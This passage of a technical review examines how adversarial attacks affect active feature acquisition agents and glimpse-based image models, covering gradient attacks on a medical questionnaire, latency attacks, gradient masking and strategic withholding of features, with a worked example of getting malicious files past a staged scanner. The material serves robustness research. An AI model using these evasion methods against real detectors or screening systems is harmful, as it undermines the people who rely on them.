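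Liu does not specify which mask the attack held fixed. If it was the mask left at the end of an ordinary interview, and the attack changed only the answers marked as read, then the attack targeted the guesser when it had only some of the answers. If every entry in the mask was 1, the attack targeted a classifier that had all the answers.

A third possibility is that the mask was partial but the attack also changed the answer slots for questions the agent had not asked. The formula permits this because it computes a gradient for every slot. The guesser would then receive nonzero values where its training data always had zeros. No patient can cause that, since the system fills a slot only after asking its question. Multiplying the answers by the mask before they reach the guesser would block the attack.

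We can't tell which of these happened from the reported sizes of the changes. If FGSM shifted all 50 features by ε, the total change would be about 7ε, or 6.3 on average over the seven strengths. If it changed only the seven or so values that the agent typically has (age, sex, race and four answers), the average would be about 2.3. The reported average is 0.905, lower than both estimates. The correction procedure may have undone most of the changes, or the software may have capped the total change rather than the change to each feature.

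Liu also does not report attacking the network that chooses the questions. In the introduction, Liu warns that tampering could lead the system to ask worse questions and miss important symptoms, but the results include no question sequences or question counts under attack. Since the system asks 4.2 questions on average and at most eight, an attacker could roughly double the interview's length.

Holding the mask fixed also ignores how the agent reacts to changed answers. If the 21-year-old had denied any limitation, the agent would probably have asked different questions, and the fixed mask would no longer match the questions asked. The new questions might make the attack fail, or they might make it easier. A fixed-mask attack is realistic for someone who edits the answers after the interview, but for a static attacker it is accurate only if the agent still asks the same questions.

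The experiment did not include a full-information classifier for comparison. Liu instead compares the results with success rates of 15 to 25 percent attributed to earlier work on medical images, and suggests that models of tabular data may be more vulnerable. But those classifiers differ in their data, their design and the attacks they faced, so the comparison cannot show which difference caused the gap, or whether partial observation contributed to it. Of the four routes described earlier (unseen changes, false early evidence, wasted budget and steering), the experiment comes closest to testing false early evidence, and only if the attack used a partial mask.

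### Other direct attacks, including attacks on cost

An earlier test had the opposite result. In *A Transferable and Automatic Tuning of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lavie, Shabtai and Katz (2022) built CETRA, an agent that decides whether a web page is a phishing page. It can call on five detectors, and after each one returns a score, it either runs another or classifies the page. The scores are features that take running time to acquire, so this is AFA under another name. Lavie and colleagues tested CETRA against attacks meant to get a phishing page past it and attacks meant to waste its computing resources, and describe it as "highly robust" to both.

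How much time an attacker could waste depends on the rewards used to train CETRA. On the larger of the two datasets, one version took 17.7 seconds per page. Running all five detectors takes about 19 seconds, so an attacker could add very little. Another version took 0.0025 seconds, and its F1 score, which accounts for both missed phishing pages and false alarms, was only 1.8 points lower. Forcing that version to run every detector would multiply its running time by about 7,500. Showing that the slow version resists such attacks would therefore be weak evidence that the fast one does.

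The two studies do not necessarily conflict. Liu altered the numbers that go into the predictor, whereas a phisher controls the page and its address and can change the detectors' scores only indirectly. Each of CETRA's features is also the output of a trained detector that combines a good deal of evidence, while a feature in the questionnaire is often a single yes or no.

Most research on attacks that make a system use more resources concerns networks designed to save computation, like the multi-exit networks described earlier. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) identifies ILFO as the earliest such attack. ILFO made small changes to the input that eliminated up to 100 percent of adaptive networks' savings in computation. Another attack, SAME, made early-exit language models up to five times slower.

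WAFFLE, another study in the survey, found universal triggers that slow such models down. Adversarial training did not prevent the slowdown, but cleaning up the text first, for instance with a conversational model, worked comparatively well. A questionnaire could use a similar defence by checking answers for contradictions before the agent acts on them. However, it could check only the answers given so far, whereas text cleaning can use the whole input.

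### What AFA research usually tests instead

Papers on new AFA methods seldom test them against an attacker. Norcliffe and colleagues came closer than most by testing random noise. They computed the labels of three synthetic datasets, then added noise to the features and counted how many features each method read before it had all the relevant ones. On the second dataset, the strongest noise raised the count from 4.5 to 6.8 for GDFS, a greedy method, and from 4.1 to 4.8 for their own method, SEFA. Noise can disrupt the choice of features as well as the prediction, and it affects some methods much more than others.

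An attacker can do far more damage than noise of the same size. In a linear score with 50 features of equal weight w, each of which can shift by 0.1, random shifts mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.7w. An attacker who picks the direction of every shift can move it by 5w, about seven times as far.

The models in the noise test had probably also had a chance to adapt to noise during training, whereas an agent facing an attacker has usually trained on clean cases. One of the comparison methods reads features in the same order for everybody, so noise in a test case cannot affect its choices. But on the first dataset, the number of features it read rose from 6.0 to 7.3 at one noise level and returned to 6.0 at the next, which implies that it had learned a new order from noisy training data.

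Shaham and colleagues ran a milder test of AdaptiveFS. They started each interview by giving the agent the answer to one randomly chosen question, and its AUC fell from 0.865 to 0.862. The policy evidently performs almost as well from an unfamiliar starting point when the extra answer is true.

The standard benchmark does not cover tampering either. Schütz and colleagues compared methods on 11 datasets by accuracy or F1 score at a given acquisition cost, and Meng and colleagues evaluated their student network the same way in November 2026. These scores measure performance on ordinary cases, so two methods with identical scores could differ greatly in how many false answers it takes to mislead them.

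### An experiment that would isolate partial observation

The benchmark does contain a useful tool for a better experiment. Some AFA methods train their own predictor, which makes it hard to tell whether a good result comes from better questions or better predictions. Schütz and colleagues therefore also evaluate every method with one shared predictor that accepts any set of features. The same approach would work under attack. The health survey would suit the purpose, with five versions of the questionnaire that all use the same predictor:

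| Version | Answers the predictor receives | What changes from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | All of them | – |
| Fixed | The same eight questions for everyone | Fewer answers |
| Frozen | Eight questions the agent chose for the truthful patient | Questions chosen for each person |
| Rerun | Eight questions the agent chooses after hearing the false answers | Steering becomes possible |
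| Early stopping | As above, but the agent may stop before eight | The stopping rule |

All five would also receive the person's true age, sex and race, which a clinic has on file. The attack budget would be the number of survey questions the attacker could answer falsely, and every false answer would have to be one the survey allows. The attacker would plan a separate attack on each version, because an attack designed for the complete questionnaire may waste false answers on questions the agent never asks.

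If the eight questions have yes/no answers, a patient can answer them in at most 2^8 = 256 ways. A computer can try all of these, with the agent reacting to each answer, and find the smallest number of lies that changes the prediction. This search would not need gradients, which can be misleading when a system makes discrete choices. The few numerical answers, such as body mass index, would need a short list of values to try. The complete version has 47 features that a patient could falsify, which gives 17,343 combinations of up to three lies per person. Testing them all would take little compute with a network of this size.

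The main result for each version would be the share of people whose prediction changes after one, two or three lies. The test cases should include equal numbers of people who died and people who survived, with separate results for each group. All five versions should classify these cases correctly before the attack, so that differences in ordinary accuracy don't distort the comparison. A separately trained full-information classifier would also make the comparison fairer, since a predictor built to handle missing answers may be unusually weak when it has all of them.

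If one lie fools the complete version as often as the others, the weakness is in the predictor, not in reading fewer answers. A much higher success rate against the fixed version than the complete one would suggest that the loss of evidence is to blame, which is a problem for any short questionnaire. Only a further rise in the last three rows would count against adaptive questioning itself. The rerun version could also be harder to fool than the frozen one if a false answer tends to prompt questions that expose the truth.

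For attacks that aim to lengthen the questionnaire, the same search would find the most questions that a given number of lies can add in the early-stopping version. AdaptiveFS is one reinforcement learner on one task, so the comparison would need repeating with greedy agents and on other datasets from the benchmark.

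## Are image models that look at one patch at a time harder to fool?

Some image classifiers read a photograph as a series of small patches, called glimpses, and use what they have seen so far to choose where to look next. This design is usually called hard attention. Since 2015, researchers have been testing whether it protects against attacks, with conflicting results. The evidence now suggests that it gives little protection by itself. Where these models did resist attacks, the likely reasons were adversarial training, a shrunken image or an attack that was too weak.

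### Hard and soft attention

*Near-Optimal Glimpse Sequences for Improved Hard Attention Neural Network Training* (2019) treats each glimpse as an experiment to find out the class label. This makes hard attention a form of AFA, with patches of pixels as the features. In *FoAViS*, Hassler, Henrich and colleagues (2026) list the parts that such models have shared since 2014. One part cuts out the glimpse, a network processes it, and a memory combines it with earlier glimpses. A fixation policy then picks the next location, and a final module produces the answer. In AFA terms, the fixation policy is the acquisition policy and the final module is the predictor.

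In many of these models, unlike in AFA, the policy has some information about patches it has not read. Several begin with a low-resolution view of the whole image. In *Saccader* (Elsayed, Kornblith and Le, 2019), the network that chooses the patches processes the entire image, and only the classifier is restricted to the chosen ones. An attacker could change which patches this model chooses by altering pixels its classifier never reads, which is impossible in AFA.

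Soft attention processes every part of the image and gives each part a weight. Elsayed and colleagues note that the final decision may still depend on features with small weights. A soft sequential model recalculates the weights over several steps, so its focus moves around the image. It still reads every feature, so attacks on such models are only partly comparable to attacks on AFA agents.

### The original claim

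In *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015) proposed that looking at selected regions protects against attacks. For each of three networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they searched for the smallest change to each photograph that would make the network fail. They counted an answer as correct if the true label was among the network's five best guesses. On one network, AlexNet, the attack cut accuracy from 78 percent to 0.5 percent. Cropping the attacked photographs to the object, which human annotators had located, brought the same network's accuracy back to 78 percent. With three crops chosen by software that predicts which regions stand out, accuracy was 71 percent.

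Their explanation is that a network's score is roughly linear for small changes to an object it recognises. If x is the photograph, ε the attacker's change and w the network's local weights, the score is about w·x + w·ε, and the attacker chooses ε to line up with w. Cropping and resizing, written T, changes the score to about w·T(x) + w·T(ε). The first term hardly changes, because the network has learned in training to recognise objects at many sizes and positions. It has had no such training on the attacker's change, so the second term shrinks.

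The attacker in this experiment did not plan for the crop. When Luo and colleagues computed the attack on the cropped object, AlexNet's accuracy fell to about 2 percent. Shifting the crop slightly restored it to 77 percent, and they argued that a defender can always switch to a different crop. But they never let the attacker prepare for several crops at once. The smallest change that fools the model also leaves a photograph barely on the wrong side of the decision boundary, so almost any disturbance might restore the correct label. They did find that cropping helped against larger changes that were still almost invisible, and suggested that a model combining several glimpses might be more robust.

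### The first white-box test

Elsayed and colleagues tested that idea four years later. They attacked Saccader, a hard-attention model that reads six patches of 77 by 77 pixels from a photograph of 224 by 224, choosing among 361 positions. They also attacked an older hard-attention model, DRAM, and two networks that use the whole image. The attacker could change each pixel by at most 2/255 of the brightness range, which is too little to see.

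The researchers used two white-box attacks. PGD follows the gradient, as in the questionnaire experiment. SPSA needs no gradient because it tries random changes and compares the model's outputs. SPSA could make up to 819,200 predictions per photograph, so they limited the test to 3,906 photographs.

| Model | What the classifier uses | Accuracy without attack | Under SPSA | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
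| Saccader | Six chosen patches | 70.1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| DRAM | Chosen patches | 66.6% | 5.2% | 0.9% |
| BagNet-77-lowD | Patches at every position | 72.0% | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| ResNet-v2-50 | The whole image | 76.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Elsayed and colleagues concluded that none of the attention models was "meaningfully robust" against a white-box attacker. They also criticised the 2015 experiment for testing only whether an attack designed for one crop carried over to others. Other researchers had already made images that fool ordinary networks even after rescaling, rotation or shifting, so an attack that works across many crops was plausible.

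The table can't show whether reading fewer patches makes a model easier to fool. Saccader's classifier started out as BagNet, so comparing those two rows comes close to isolating the effect of partial observation. But the more successful attack on each model left accuracies of 0.2 and 0.6 percent, which are too low for a difference to appear. A weaker attack that left both models with intermediate accuracy would have been more informative.

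The attack budget also matters, because it determines whether the attacker has to predict what the model will read. An attacker who may alter every pixel slightly does not need to know where the model will look, because every patch is already altered. But a patient who can lie in only three answers has to guess which questions the agent will ask. The closest equivalent for images would be an attacker who can repaint a few patches completely.

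### More attention steps, and a case of steering

*Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* (Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues, 2019) combines soft sequential attention with adversarial training. The model first turns the whole photograph into a 28 by 28 grid of features. At each step, four attention heads each query the grid and get back a sum of its features, weighted towards the positions that best match the query. The results update the model's memory, which produces the next queries.

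The attacker could change each pixel by up to 16/255 and tried to make the model give a particular wrong label, picked at random. All the models in this table, including the one without attention, had the same kind of adversarial training.

| Model | Accuracy without attack | After 100 PGD steps | After 1,000 PGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, no added attention | 70.7% | 36.9% | 29.5% |
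| 2 attention steps | 72.3% | 40.1% | 34.0% |
| 4 attention steps | 72.5% | 42.5% | 38.0% |
| 8 attention steps | 72.1% | 42.6% | 38.5% |
| 16 attention steps | 72.5% | 44.2% | 38.7% |

More attention steps made the model more robust, but nearly all the gain against the longest attack came in the first four steps. With a stronger version of adversarial training, the 16-step model kept 46.1 percent accuracy, compared with 36.2 percent for the ResNet. The advantage was much smaller against an attacker who would accept any wrong label, with 9.8 percent accuracy for the 16-step model and 6.3 percent for the ResNet.

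Attention itself seems to have helped, since the comparison network also had adversarial training. But the model has the whole image from the start, so extra steps add computation but no new features. The result therefore does not imply that an AFA agent would become more robust by reading more features.

The same experiments produced the clearest observed case of steering. In one attack on the 16-step model, the attacker's target label was "bloodhound". Some attention heads stayed on the main object in the photograph, but the attack drew others to a group of branches in the background. It had also altered the branches to look slightly like a bloodhound, which was visible on close inspection, and the model gave that label.

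Zoran and colleagues report that attacks often worked this way but do not give a count. Such a diversion might harm a hard-attention model more, because a hard model that moves to the branches may miss the real object altogether, while a soft model always gives the object some weight. An attacker can also steer a model by preventing it from moving. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) describes an attack designed to stop a movable camera from changing its viewpoint.

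### A model with partly random glimpses

*Recurrent Attention Model with Log-Polar Mapping Is Robust Against Adversarial Attacks* (Kiritani and Ono, 2020) reports the most favourable white-box results for hard attention. The model samples each glimpse densely near its centre and more sparsely towards its edge, roughly as the eye does. Its policy receives only the glimpses, so the model is closer to AFA than Saccader is.

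They used the same limit as Elsayed and colleagues, 2/255 per pixel, and attacked only photographs that the model had classified correctly. On photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, PGD succeeded 88 percent of the time and SPSA 35 percent. At the original image sizes, the rates fell to 48 and 10 percent. Against Saccader, both attacks had succeeded on more than 99 percent of such photographs.

Weaker attacks may explain part of this difference. The model starts at a random position and adds random noise to every later position, so a change to the image that works on one run may fail on the next. The PGD attack used only the gradient of the classifying part of the model and did not account for how each change would move the glimpses. SPSA compares outputs for slightly different images, and random movement of the glimpses makes those comparisons unreliable. This could explain why SPSA did much worse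 than PGD here, although the two were about equally effective against Saccader.

An attacker can handle randomness by searching for a change that works on average over many runs. Kiritani and Ono do not report trying this, but they found that smaller PGD steps made the attack more successful, which suggests that a stronger attack was possible.

### Does a shrunken image explain the later results?

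*Multi-Glimpse Network* (2021) also claimed that reading glimpses makes a model inherently more robust, and described small glimpses as crucial. A later experiment in *On Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Active Vision Systems* (Mukherjee, Ibrayev and Roy, 2024) suggests why size might matter. It tested two glimpse models with transfer attacks, in which the attacker computes the change on one network and uses it against another. GFNet looks at a shrunken copy of the photograph and then at patches of the original, while FALcon examines the image from many starting points and classifies the most promising region. When the attacker computed the changes on a ResNet-34, with a limit of 8/255 per pixel, GFNet kept 58 percent accuracy, FALcon 50 percent and an ordinary ResNet-50 31 percent.

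Mukherjee and colleagues then measured how much shrinking the image contributes. This table shows accuracy when the attacker computed the changes on the ResNet-50 itself.

| Treatment of the photograph | ResNet-50 | GFNet |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked at full size, then shrunk to 96 × 96 for the ResNet-50 | 46.0% | 51.9% |
| Attacked at full size, then shrunk to 128 × 128 for the ResNet-50 | 51.4% | 46.0% |
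| Shrunk to 96 × 96, then attacked | 0.3% | 18.0% |

Without any shrinking, the attack had reduced the ResNet-50's accuracy to zero. Just shrinking the attacked photographs brought its accuracy close to GFNet's at one size and above GFNet's at the other, although the ResNet-50 had never trained on small images. Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, which removes much of the attacker's fine noise. When the attacker worked on photographs that were already small, GFNet lost most of its accuracy. It still did better than the ResNet-50, but the attack targeted the ResNet-50 directly and was only transferred to GFNet.

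Most AFA agents would not get this benefit, because a blood test result or a yes/no answer reaches the agent as a single value, with no neighbours to average it with. The researchers also turned off GFNet's stopping rule, so it took all its glimpses even when it was already confident. They left white-box attacks to future work.

*Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* (2023) bears less directly on the question. It tried 49 viewing points on each attacked image and measured the model's accuracy with the best one. That accuracy is an upper limit, since finding the best point requires knowing the right answer, and an attacker would try to lead the model to a bad point.

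*Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues, 2026) reports an average robustness gain of 27 percent over a standard transformer across 12 attacks, without adversarial training. Its model selects which parts of the image to process at each layer, but it starts with the whole image, and later layers can still use the parts it skips. None of these tests overturns the 2019 white-box result. Robustness has also not become a standard measure in this field. Hassler and colleagues compared 24 models in October 2026 using six criteria, none of which concerned attacks.

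### Why a failed attack can be misleading

If a policy always picks the highest-scoring patch, a tiny change in the input usually doesn't alter the choice, so the gradient of that choice is zero and a gradient attack can't use it to find changes that would alter the choice. A slightly larger change may switch the model to a different patch. The gradient doesn't predict this switch, and the attacker may have used many steps to alter a patch that the model no longer reads.

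A gradient-based attack can fail when a model's choice of patches has no useful gradient, even if the model is easy to fool. Saccader's choices have no useful gradient, but PGD succeeded using only the gradient of its classifier. Elsayed and colleagues add that choices without a gradient may hinder adversarial training, which needs effective attacks to learn from.

Training by reinforcement learning can also cause gradient attacks to miss a model's weaknesses. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) compared reinforcement learning with standard training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In reinforcement learning, the network guesses a label and receives a reward if it is right. Their classifiers received the whole image and made a single prediction, so partial observation played no role.

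| Attack | Standard training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| PGD, limit of 7 on the total change | 5.0% | 55.8% |
| PGD, limit of 8/255 on each pixel value | 13.4% | 15.8% |
| Main gradient attack in AutoAttack | 15.4% | 16.7% |
| Transferred from the standard network | – | 8.3% |

The increase from 5 to 56 percent depends on one type of attack. Attacks transferred from the standard network reduced the new network's accuracy to 8 percent. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, reinforcement learning raised accuracy under PGD from 2.5 to 13.1 percent. The main gradient attack in the stronger AutoAttack suite removed that advantage, leaving accuracy at 4.8 percent with standard training and 4.2 percent with reinforcement learning.

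Zou and colleagues found that the reinforcement-learning network had smaller gradients, which kept changing direction during the attack, so successive PGD steps partly cancelled out. Inputs that fool the network still existed but were harder for PGD to find.

Their own figures are enough to prove this. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, and the total change is the square root of the summed squares. If no value changes by more than 16/255, the total is at most

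(16/255) × √3072 ≈ 3.48

A limit of 3.5 on the total change therefore allows every image that the 16/255 limit allows. PGD with the 16/255 limit cut the reinforcement-learning network's accuracy to 4.2 percent, so the network's true accuracy under the 3.5 limit cannot be higher than that. Yet PGD with the 3.5 limit left the measured accuracy at 65.5 percent.

This is a warning for AFA because many agents learn by reinforcement learning. Zou and colleagues cite a 2020 paper on classification with costly features, by Janisch, Pevný and Lisý, as evidence that using reinforcement learning to choose which features to read makes a model more resilient. A failed gradient attack would not establish that. A simple additional check is to train a full-information classifier in the standard way, compute attacks on it, and see whether they also fool the agent. But when a gradient attack succeeds, as in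 the questionnaire experiment, the weakness is real, provided that someone could supply the altered input.

The extent of the problem depends on which part of the agent learned from rewards. Saccader used rewards only to learn which patches to choose. Its classifier learned from labelled examples as usual, so its gradient remained useful to an attacker. An agent that also learns its final predictions from rewards could look much more robust than it is.

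On CIFAR-10, a model trained with both reinforcement learning and adversarial training kept 36 percent accuracy under AutoAttack's main gradient attack, compared with 25 percent for adversarial training alone. On CIFAR-100, the combined method did slightly worse, at 18 percent compared with 19.

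## What if the attacker withholds features instead of changing them?

Withholding a feature is often easier than falsifying it, and harder to penalise because people also leave gaps for innocent reasons. A patient can skip a question without lying, and a malware author can make a test crash without forging its result. Withholding suits an attack on AFA particularly well because an AFA agent always predicts from incomplete data. In the usual formal set-up, which Norcliffe and colleagues follow, each feature has either a value or a symbol for "missing", and every combination is a valid input.

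A single symbol for "missing" covers both questions the agent hasn't asked and questions it asked but got no answer to. If a refusal leaves the agent's state unchanged, a deterministic policy will ask the same question again, so a working system needs a separate mark for refusals. *Cascade Submodular Maximization* (2019) models refusals when choosing questions for online personality quizzes. Customers answer each question with a certain probability, may select "Prefer Not to Answer", and may quit after a sensitive question. But these refusals are random, whereas an attacker refuses when the true answer would hurt them.

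Attackers can also delete values from training data. In *Exploiting the Data Gap*, Koyuncu, Gittens and colleagues (2024) made statistically significant features look insignificant by removing less than 20 percent of the data. This is a poisoning attack, whereas withholding features from a trained agent is an evasion attack.

### Training for the worst deletion

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, trained linear classifiers to withstand an adversary who deletes up to K features from each case. Deleting a feature sets it to zero, and the classifier does not know which zeros are deletions. The label y is +1 or −1, and the classifier predicts the sign of its score w·x, where w is the list of weights. Training solves this problem:

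min over w of ½‖w‖² + C · Σᵢ max over deletions of [1 − yᵢ(w·x̃ᵢ)]₊

Here x̃ᵢ is case i after the deletion, and [ ]₊ turns negative numbers into zero. A case therefore adds to the loss unless its score is on the correct side of zero by at least 1. The first term discourages large weights, and C sets the balance between the two terms. This is a minimax problem because the trainer minimises a loss that the adversary maximises. The adversary does best by deleting the K features with the largest yᵢwⱼxᵢⱼ, which contribute most to the correct answer.

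An invented example shows how this spreads the weight. Suppose there are four readings and two training cases, (3, 1, 1, 1) with label +1 and (−3, −1, −1, −1) with label −1. Without an adversary, the smallest weights that give both cases a margin of 1 are 1/4 for the first reading and 1/12 for each of the others. The first reading then contributes three quarters of the score, so deleting it cuts the margin from 1 to 0.25.

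With K = 1, the margin must still be 1 after the attacker deletes any one reading. The three weaker readings must reach 1 without the first, so each needs a weight of 1/3, while the first needs only 1/9. Every reading then contributes 1/3 to the score, and deleting any one lowers the score from 4/3 to 1.

This protection can also cause errors. If the first reading is right and the other three are wrong, as in (3, −1, −1, −1) with label +1, the robust classifier scores −2/3 and is wrong, whereas the ordinary one scores 0.5 and is correct.

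Globerson and Roweis compared their method with an ordinary support vector machine, which solves the same problem without the adversary. On pairs of handwritten digits, they deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels, and their classifier lost less accuracy. They had trained it for worst-case deletions but deleted the test pixels at random. Van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*, later did better on this kind of test by training for random deletions. They consider worst-case deletions much rarer in practice than random ones. That may be true of broken sensors, but tests with random deletions don't show how well either method would resist an attacker.

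Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009), in *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features*, give an example in which the most useful features are deleted. They took 20 features that predict a noisy label imperfectly and added two exact copies of the label as features. With one copy deleted from the test data, a support vector machine and their robust classifier both made no errors. With both copies deleted, the support vector machine was wrong 47.7 percent of the time, close to guessing, while the robust classifier was wrong 22 percent of the time, close to the best possible rate.

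Dekel and colleagues conclude that relying on few features makes a classifier more vulnerable to deletion, so they spread the weight across features as widely as they can. An AFA agent incurs an acquisition cost for every feature it reads, so the same approach would be expensive.

### Applicants who hide unfavourable features

*Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2021) studies people who want a particular label, such as a loan approval, and leave out whatever counts against them. They can hide any number of features but cannot falsify any. For instance, many US college applicants take both standard admission tests, the SAT and the ACT, and can leave out the worse score. The college cannot distinguish those who do from applicants who took just one test.

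If no applicant had an innocent reason for leaving gaps, the college could reject every incomplete application, and no one would gain by hiding information. An AFA agent has a slight advantage over the college because it can distinguish features it didn't request from features that were refused, so it could penalise only refusals. But some patients really can't take a particular test, and the penalty would fall on them too.

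Krishnaswamy and colleagues call a classifier truthful if hiding features never helps. If f(x) is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, this means that f(x) ≥ f(x′) whenever someone can turn x into x′ by leaving features out. For example, a college that wants to accept anyone with a high ACT score and no SAT score must also accept people with a high ACT score and a low SAT score, because they can hide the SAT score. In the paper's example, the best policy is to reject both groups, including the honest applicants who took only the ACT.

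Requiring truthfulness costs nothing compared with letting people hide features. For any classifier f, define f′(x) as the best result that a person with features x could get from f by hiding some of them. If people respond optimally, f′ gives everyone the same result as f, and nobody gains by hiding anything from f′. The researchers therefore looked for the best truthful classifier, in three ways:

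- **MINCUT** lists the possible inputs and estimates how many errors accepting or rejecting each one would cause. It then finds the assignment with the fewest errors that never accepts x′ while rejecting an x that could become x′. This is optimal if the true distribution is known. With many features, however, most new cases match nothing in the training data.
- **HILL-CLIMBING** combines several classifiers, each with its own fixed subset of features. Each one rejects anybody with a gap in its subset, and a person needs acceptance from only one of them. Revealing another feature can only give a person more chances. Training updates the classifiers in turn, fitting each to the cases that all the others reject, until the error stops falling.
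- **IC-LR** is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, with no negative weights allowed. All features are zero or above and a gap counts as zero, so an answer can only add points. After each training step, the method resets any negative weight to zero. A feature that counts against people, such as debt, can enter upside down, as a maximum minus the amount owed.

They tested these methods on credit data from Australia, Germany, Poland and Taiwan. They balanced the classes, so guessing would be 50 percent accurate, and deleted 20 percent of the values at random to mimic gaps that no attacker caused. They compared the methods with an ordinary logistic regression that fills each gap with the feature's average or most common value. The table gives accuracy with all features available and numerical values grouped into ranges.

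| Method | Australia | Germany | Poland | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, honest applicants | 80.9% | 65.9% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
| Ordinary, applicants hide features | 72.3% | 55.4% | 50.3% | 50.1% |
| IC-LR | 80.5% | 65.3% | 77.3% | 66.7% |
| HILL-CLIMBING on four selected features | 79.4% | 63.2% | 69.4% | 64.9% |
| MINCUT | 53.4% | 50.3% | 49.9% | 55.0% |

The three truthful methods have one figure each because hiding features cannot improve anyone's result under them. IC-LR scored 0.4 to 3 percentage points lower than the ordinary method when applicants were honest, but 8 to 27 points higher when they hid features. MINCUT did badly here but was competitive when the researchers restricted the data to four features.

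The ordinary method failed because it filled in missing values in a way that rewards anyone who hides a true value less favourable than the filled-in one. An AFA agent with a generative model could create a similar incentive, since it predicts a missing answer from the answers it has. People whose true answer is worse than the agent predicts would then benefit from refusing to give it.

Truthful classifiers can be unfair to people who lack many features for innocent reasons, such as immigrants without a credit history. Krishnaswamy and colleagues consider this partly unavoidable, because if a blank application could succeed, everyone could submit one.

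Nair, Ghalme and colleagues (2022), in *Strategic Representation*, try to predict well despite selective disclosure instead of removing the incentive for it. In their example, a booking site chooses which of a hotel's pictures to show a customer. They note that an "unknown" category would not help, because the customer can't tell whether the site left out a picture of the balcony or the hotel doesn't have one.

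### Training against the loss of a key sensor

Reinforcement learners can also train against a simulated adversary that withholds features. In *ADMISSABLE* (Stahlhofen, Hermes and colleagues, 2026), the learner controls a simulated robot that has to move forward without falling. The adversary removes one of the robot's observations for the whole episode. As in AdaptiveFS, a zero replaces the lost value and a mask marks it as missing.

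Training aims to maximise the robot's return, its total reward over an episode, when the most damaging observation is removed. At first, it removes each observation equally often. Every 5,000 steps, the system tests the current policy without each observation i in turn and records the average return, aᵢ. It then removes observation i with a probability proportional to 1/aᵢ. If the average return is 500 without one sensor and 2,000 without another, training removes the first sensor four times as often as the second. The choice stays random because always removing the observation whose loss lowers the return most could make training unstable and cause the robot to lose its ability to manage without the others.

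Stahlhofen and colleagues compared their method with removing observations uniformly at random throughout training. They used three robots, Hopper (11 observations), Walker (17) and Ant (105), and averaged five runs. Their method gave a higher worst-case return on all three. The advantage was largest on Ant, where they call the worst case after uniform training "catastrophic". Uniform training removes any given observation in fewer than 1 percent of Ant episodes, compared with 9 percent for Hopper, so the Ant policy gets little practice without the observation it relies on most.

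The robot does not choose what to observe, and it keeps receiving all the other observations without having to request them. The result still suggests a risk for AFA, because a predictor trained on random subsets of features could also do badly when particular features are missing, even if its average accuracy is high. The experiments removed only one observation at a time. Removing more would take much more computation, since Ant has 105 single observations to test at each update but 5,460 pairs.

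*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (Sedar and Kalalas, 2026) examined detectors that look for false information in the messages vehicles broadcast to each other. Some values were naturally missing from the messages, and an attacker filled them in with plausible ones. This succeeded 58 to 78 percent of the time against a reinforcement learner, but at most 35 percent against XGBoost, a set of decision trees. Sedar and Kalalas attribute the learner's weakness to the gaps acting as camouflage. But the attack already succeeded against the learner more than 70 percent of the time when only 1 percent of values were missing, and its success rate did not rise consistently as more values went missing.

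A second attack blocked some features and put unusually low values in their place. This time the reinforcement learner did better than XGBoost. Its F1 score fell by 7.3 percent at the strongest setting, compared with about 16 percent for XGBoost. Both attacks combine withholding with falsification, so neither shows the effect of withholding alone.

### When the agent can ask something else

Unlike these classifiers and robots, an AFA agent chooses which feature to read next, so it can respond to a refusal by asking for a substitute. None of these studies tests refusals against an AFA agent, so the claims below about such agents are inferences.

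The five-test scanner from earlier stops once it reaches 90 percent confidence. If an attacker makes tests 1 and 2 falsely clear a malicious file that all five tests would otherwise flag, the file gets through. But if the attacker only makes those two tests crash, the scanner moves on to tests 3 and 4, which both flag the file.

Withholding works better on files that would pass some tests anyway. Suppose the scanner ignores crashed tests and flags the file in a tie. An attacker who knows all the results in advance can then get these shares of malicious files through:

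| Tampering allowed | Stops at 90% confidence | Majority of all five tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3% | 5.8% |
| One result withheld | 11.9% | 5.8% |
| Two results withheld | 26.3% | 26.3% |
| Any number withheld | 67.2% | 67.2% |
| One result falsified | 42.7% | 26.3% |

Early stopping makes a single withheld result more useful to the attacker. If the first three results would be a clearance, a flag and a clearance, withholding the flag leaves two clearances in a row, which ends the scan. Early stopping is no longer a disadvantage once the attacker can withhold two results. If the attacker can withhold any number of results, any file that passes at least one test gets through both scanners.

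Counting every crashed test as a flag would make withholding useless, but it would also flag more clean files, because they sometimes crash tests too. If each test crashed on 10 percent of clean files, the five-test majority would wrongly flag 13.8 percent of clean files, up from 5.8 percent with no crashes.

Refusing a question can also change which questions the agent asks next. Suppose a lender asks two questions and approves a loan at 5 points, and answers can only add points, as in IC-LR. One applicant would get 1 point for income, 3 for rent payments and 3 for savings. If the applicant answers every question, the lender asks about income and then rent, and rejects the loan at 4 points. If the applicant refuses to state their income, the lender asks about rent and savings instead, and approves the loan at 6. A truthful predictor therefore does not guarantee a truthful agent. Counting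 the refusal as one of the two questions would block this trick, but a refusal could still affect what the agent asks next.

The closest theory of this situation comes from economics. *When to Request Evidence?* (Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez, 2026) analyses a decision maker who can request test results only through someone with a stake in the outcome. That person can hide results but not falsify them, and may also run tests that nobody requested. The paper's main example is liver transplantation in the US, where hospitals must update patients' health scores on a schedule and may send extra updates in between. Hospitals promptly report changes that raise a patient's priority, but wait until the deadline to report changes that lower it.

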